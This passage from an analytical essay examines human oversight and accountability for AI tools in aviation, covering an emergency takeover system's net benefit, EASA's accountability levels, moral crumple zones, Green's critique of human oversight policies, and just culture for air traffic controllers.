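Suppose, using invented figures, that a fleet of small single-pilot aircraft flies 3 million hours a year. Each year three pilots become incapacitated, and without help all three aircraft would crash. An emergency system saves nine in ten, so it prevents 2.7 crashes a year on average. It also takes over wrongly once every 100,000 hours, or 30 times a year.

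| Wrong takeovers in which the pilot fails to regain control | Crashes caused | Crashes prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 fewer crashes |
| 10% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 more crashes |

The system is the same in both rows, and only the pilots' ability to override it differs. A regulator must therefore test the override to calculate the net benefit, so human agency criteria matter even for a system meant for pilots who cannot act.

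Reducing the assurance level could also raise the failure rate used in the calculation that justified the reduction. If less rigorous development doubled the number of wrong takeovers, the benefit would disappear once pilots failed to regain control in 4.5% of them, rather than 9%. EASA's governance board should ask for a calculation that uses the failure rate expected after the reduction.

The measured benefit of an emergency system also depends on the baseline. The same system might bring a large benefit to a pilot flying alone and a small one to an airliner with two pilots. An applicant who removed the second pilot before measuring the improvement would get an impressive but misleading result.

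### Who takes the blame

EASA holds the end user accountable at Levels 1 and 2, and says accountability at Level 3 needs separate thought. Aviation professionals who answered EASA's ethics survey named liability among the risks, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

Neogi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which one party may act and another answers for the result. Their example is an electric air taxi with an automatic hover mode. The software controls the transition to hovering, but the pilot is responsible for it and so has the extra work of repeatedly checking the displays. They add that a famous early report on human abilities called people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general, so designers can improve monitoring by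 giving people something to do.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and neglected how automation had shaped their skills and their task.

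The controller who approves the late proposal could easily end up in this position. The log would record that a trained professional with an override on her screen accepted a wrong turn, but not that she had 10 seconds to approve it and no safe alternative. The developer could use this accurate but incomplete log to blame her.

Something similar happened after the Überlingen collision. In 2004, a man whose family had died in it killed the controller who had been on duty, although investigators found extensive faults in how Skyguide had organised his work. But in 2007 a Swiss court looked further up the organisation and convicted four Skyguide employees, including managers, of negligent homicide.

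ECA and IFALPA add that unclear liability can change decisions before anything goes wrong. If a controller rejects a tool's proposal because she doubts it and the aircraft then come too close, the record shows that she overruled a certified system, whereas if she had accepted it, she could at least point to the tool. A controller who worries about her licence may therefore accept advice she thinks is wrong. The associations want end users' control, understanding and authority to match their accountability.

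In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies, mostly outside aviation, and argues that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies require. The policies can then do harm by making a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency that could not justify using an unreliable algorithm alone can add a human reviewer and present that person as the safeguard.

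Evidence about AI explanations gives this argument some support. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect AI recommendations. The paper concludes that a record of human acceptance does not prove that the accepted work is right. A regulator who treated the controller's approval as proof of a safe turn would make the mistake Green describes.

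### Matching responsibility to control

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. The evidence requirement is close to the assurance case for the conflict tool. Aviation is better placed to enforce it than most fields Green studied, because an authority can refuse approval before anyone uses the tool. The test addresses Green's concern only if failing it has consequences. If an authority saw controllers accept 45% of wrong proposals and responded by requiring another training course, it would still be using the controllers to legitimise the tool.

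Testing also helps with Elish's problem. If the applicant has measured how long an override takes, an investigator can compare that figure with the time the controller had. If an override takes 60 seconds and the controller had 40 seconds' warning, that would suggest the designer was responsible, or the service provider if its staff cuts had slowed the controller down. To make this comparison, investigators need to know what was on the screen. ECA and IFALPA want to be able to reconstruct this reliably, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists tamper-proof logs and replay tools for air traffic control.

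Aviation also has a principle of not punishing honest error, called just culture. EU law defines it as a culture in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", while gross negligence and wilful violations remain punishable. The principle is meant to encourage reporting, since controllers who expect punishment will not admit that they have stopped checking the tool's proposals.

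Just culture protects the controller less well if her employer has written a procedure she cannot follow. If the manual requires her to check every proposal fully, but the tool produces more than she has time to check, she has to break the rule to do her job. After an accident, a lawyer could call this a violation instead of an error. To make the protection reliable, a provider has to test its procedures as well as its tools. Just culture also operates mainly between staff, employers and aviation authorities, and a criminal court may take a different view.

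At Level 3B, there is no end user to hold accountable. Yi suggests holding everyone in the chain of decisions accountable, from the designer who set the system's objectives to the operator who deployed it and the regulator who approved it. This is sensible, but a long chain lets each party blame the next. The authority could prevent this by naming, before approval, who answers for each assumption, such as the staffing level or the quality of the radar data.

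Such a rule would give companies a new reason to keep a human in a nominal role. If the manufacturer were accountable at Level 3 but the end user bore the burden at Level 2, a company could avoid a great deal of liability by assigning a supervisor to a system that nobody can override in time. In that case, the authority should hold the company to the Level 3 accountability rules, whatever level the company claims.
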